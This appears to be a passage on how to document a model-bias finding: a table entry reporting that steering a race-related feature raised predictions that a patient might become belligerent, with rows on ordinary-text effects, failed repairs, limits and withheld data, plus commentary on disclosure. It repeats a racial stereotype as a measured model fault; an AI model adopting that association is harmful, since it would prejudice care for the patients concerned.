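| Effect when steered | "Yes" answers to whether a patient might become belligerent rose by 51 percentage points. Steering does not show how often this happens in normal use. |
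| Effect in ordinary text | For belligerence, not reported. In three other tasks, changing only the stated race produced small but statistically significant differences. |
| Failed repairs | Setting seven race-related features to zero changed the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" by 1.1% or less. It slightly narrowed the racial gap in one of the three tasks. An instruction not to make assumptions about race worked better in two tasks but overcorrected in the third. |
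| Limits | One source of hospital records, two racial groups and English text. Other autoencoders might give different results. |
| Withheld | Passages from patients' notes, because the hospital database limits who may read them. The entry describes their themes instead. |
| Not withheld | The feature's direction, because Gemma Scope is already public, and the code for repeating the experiments. |

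Separate rows for the two effects make it harder for a journalist or lawyer to quote the 51-point figure as if it described the model's ordinary behaviour. A hospital that sees "not reported" knows which test to run before it uses the model.

The entry repeats a stereotype, so a developer should state above it that the associations are faults in the model. A company would be most tempted to leave out the row on failed repairs, since including it means admitting to a known problem without a solution. That row is also the most likely to stop a customer from relying on a repair that doesn't work.
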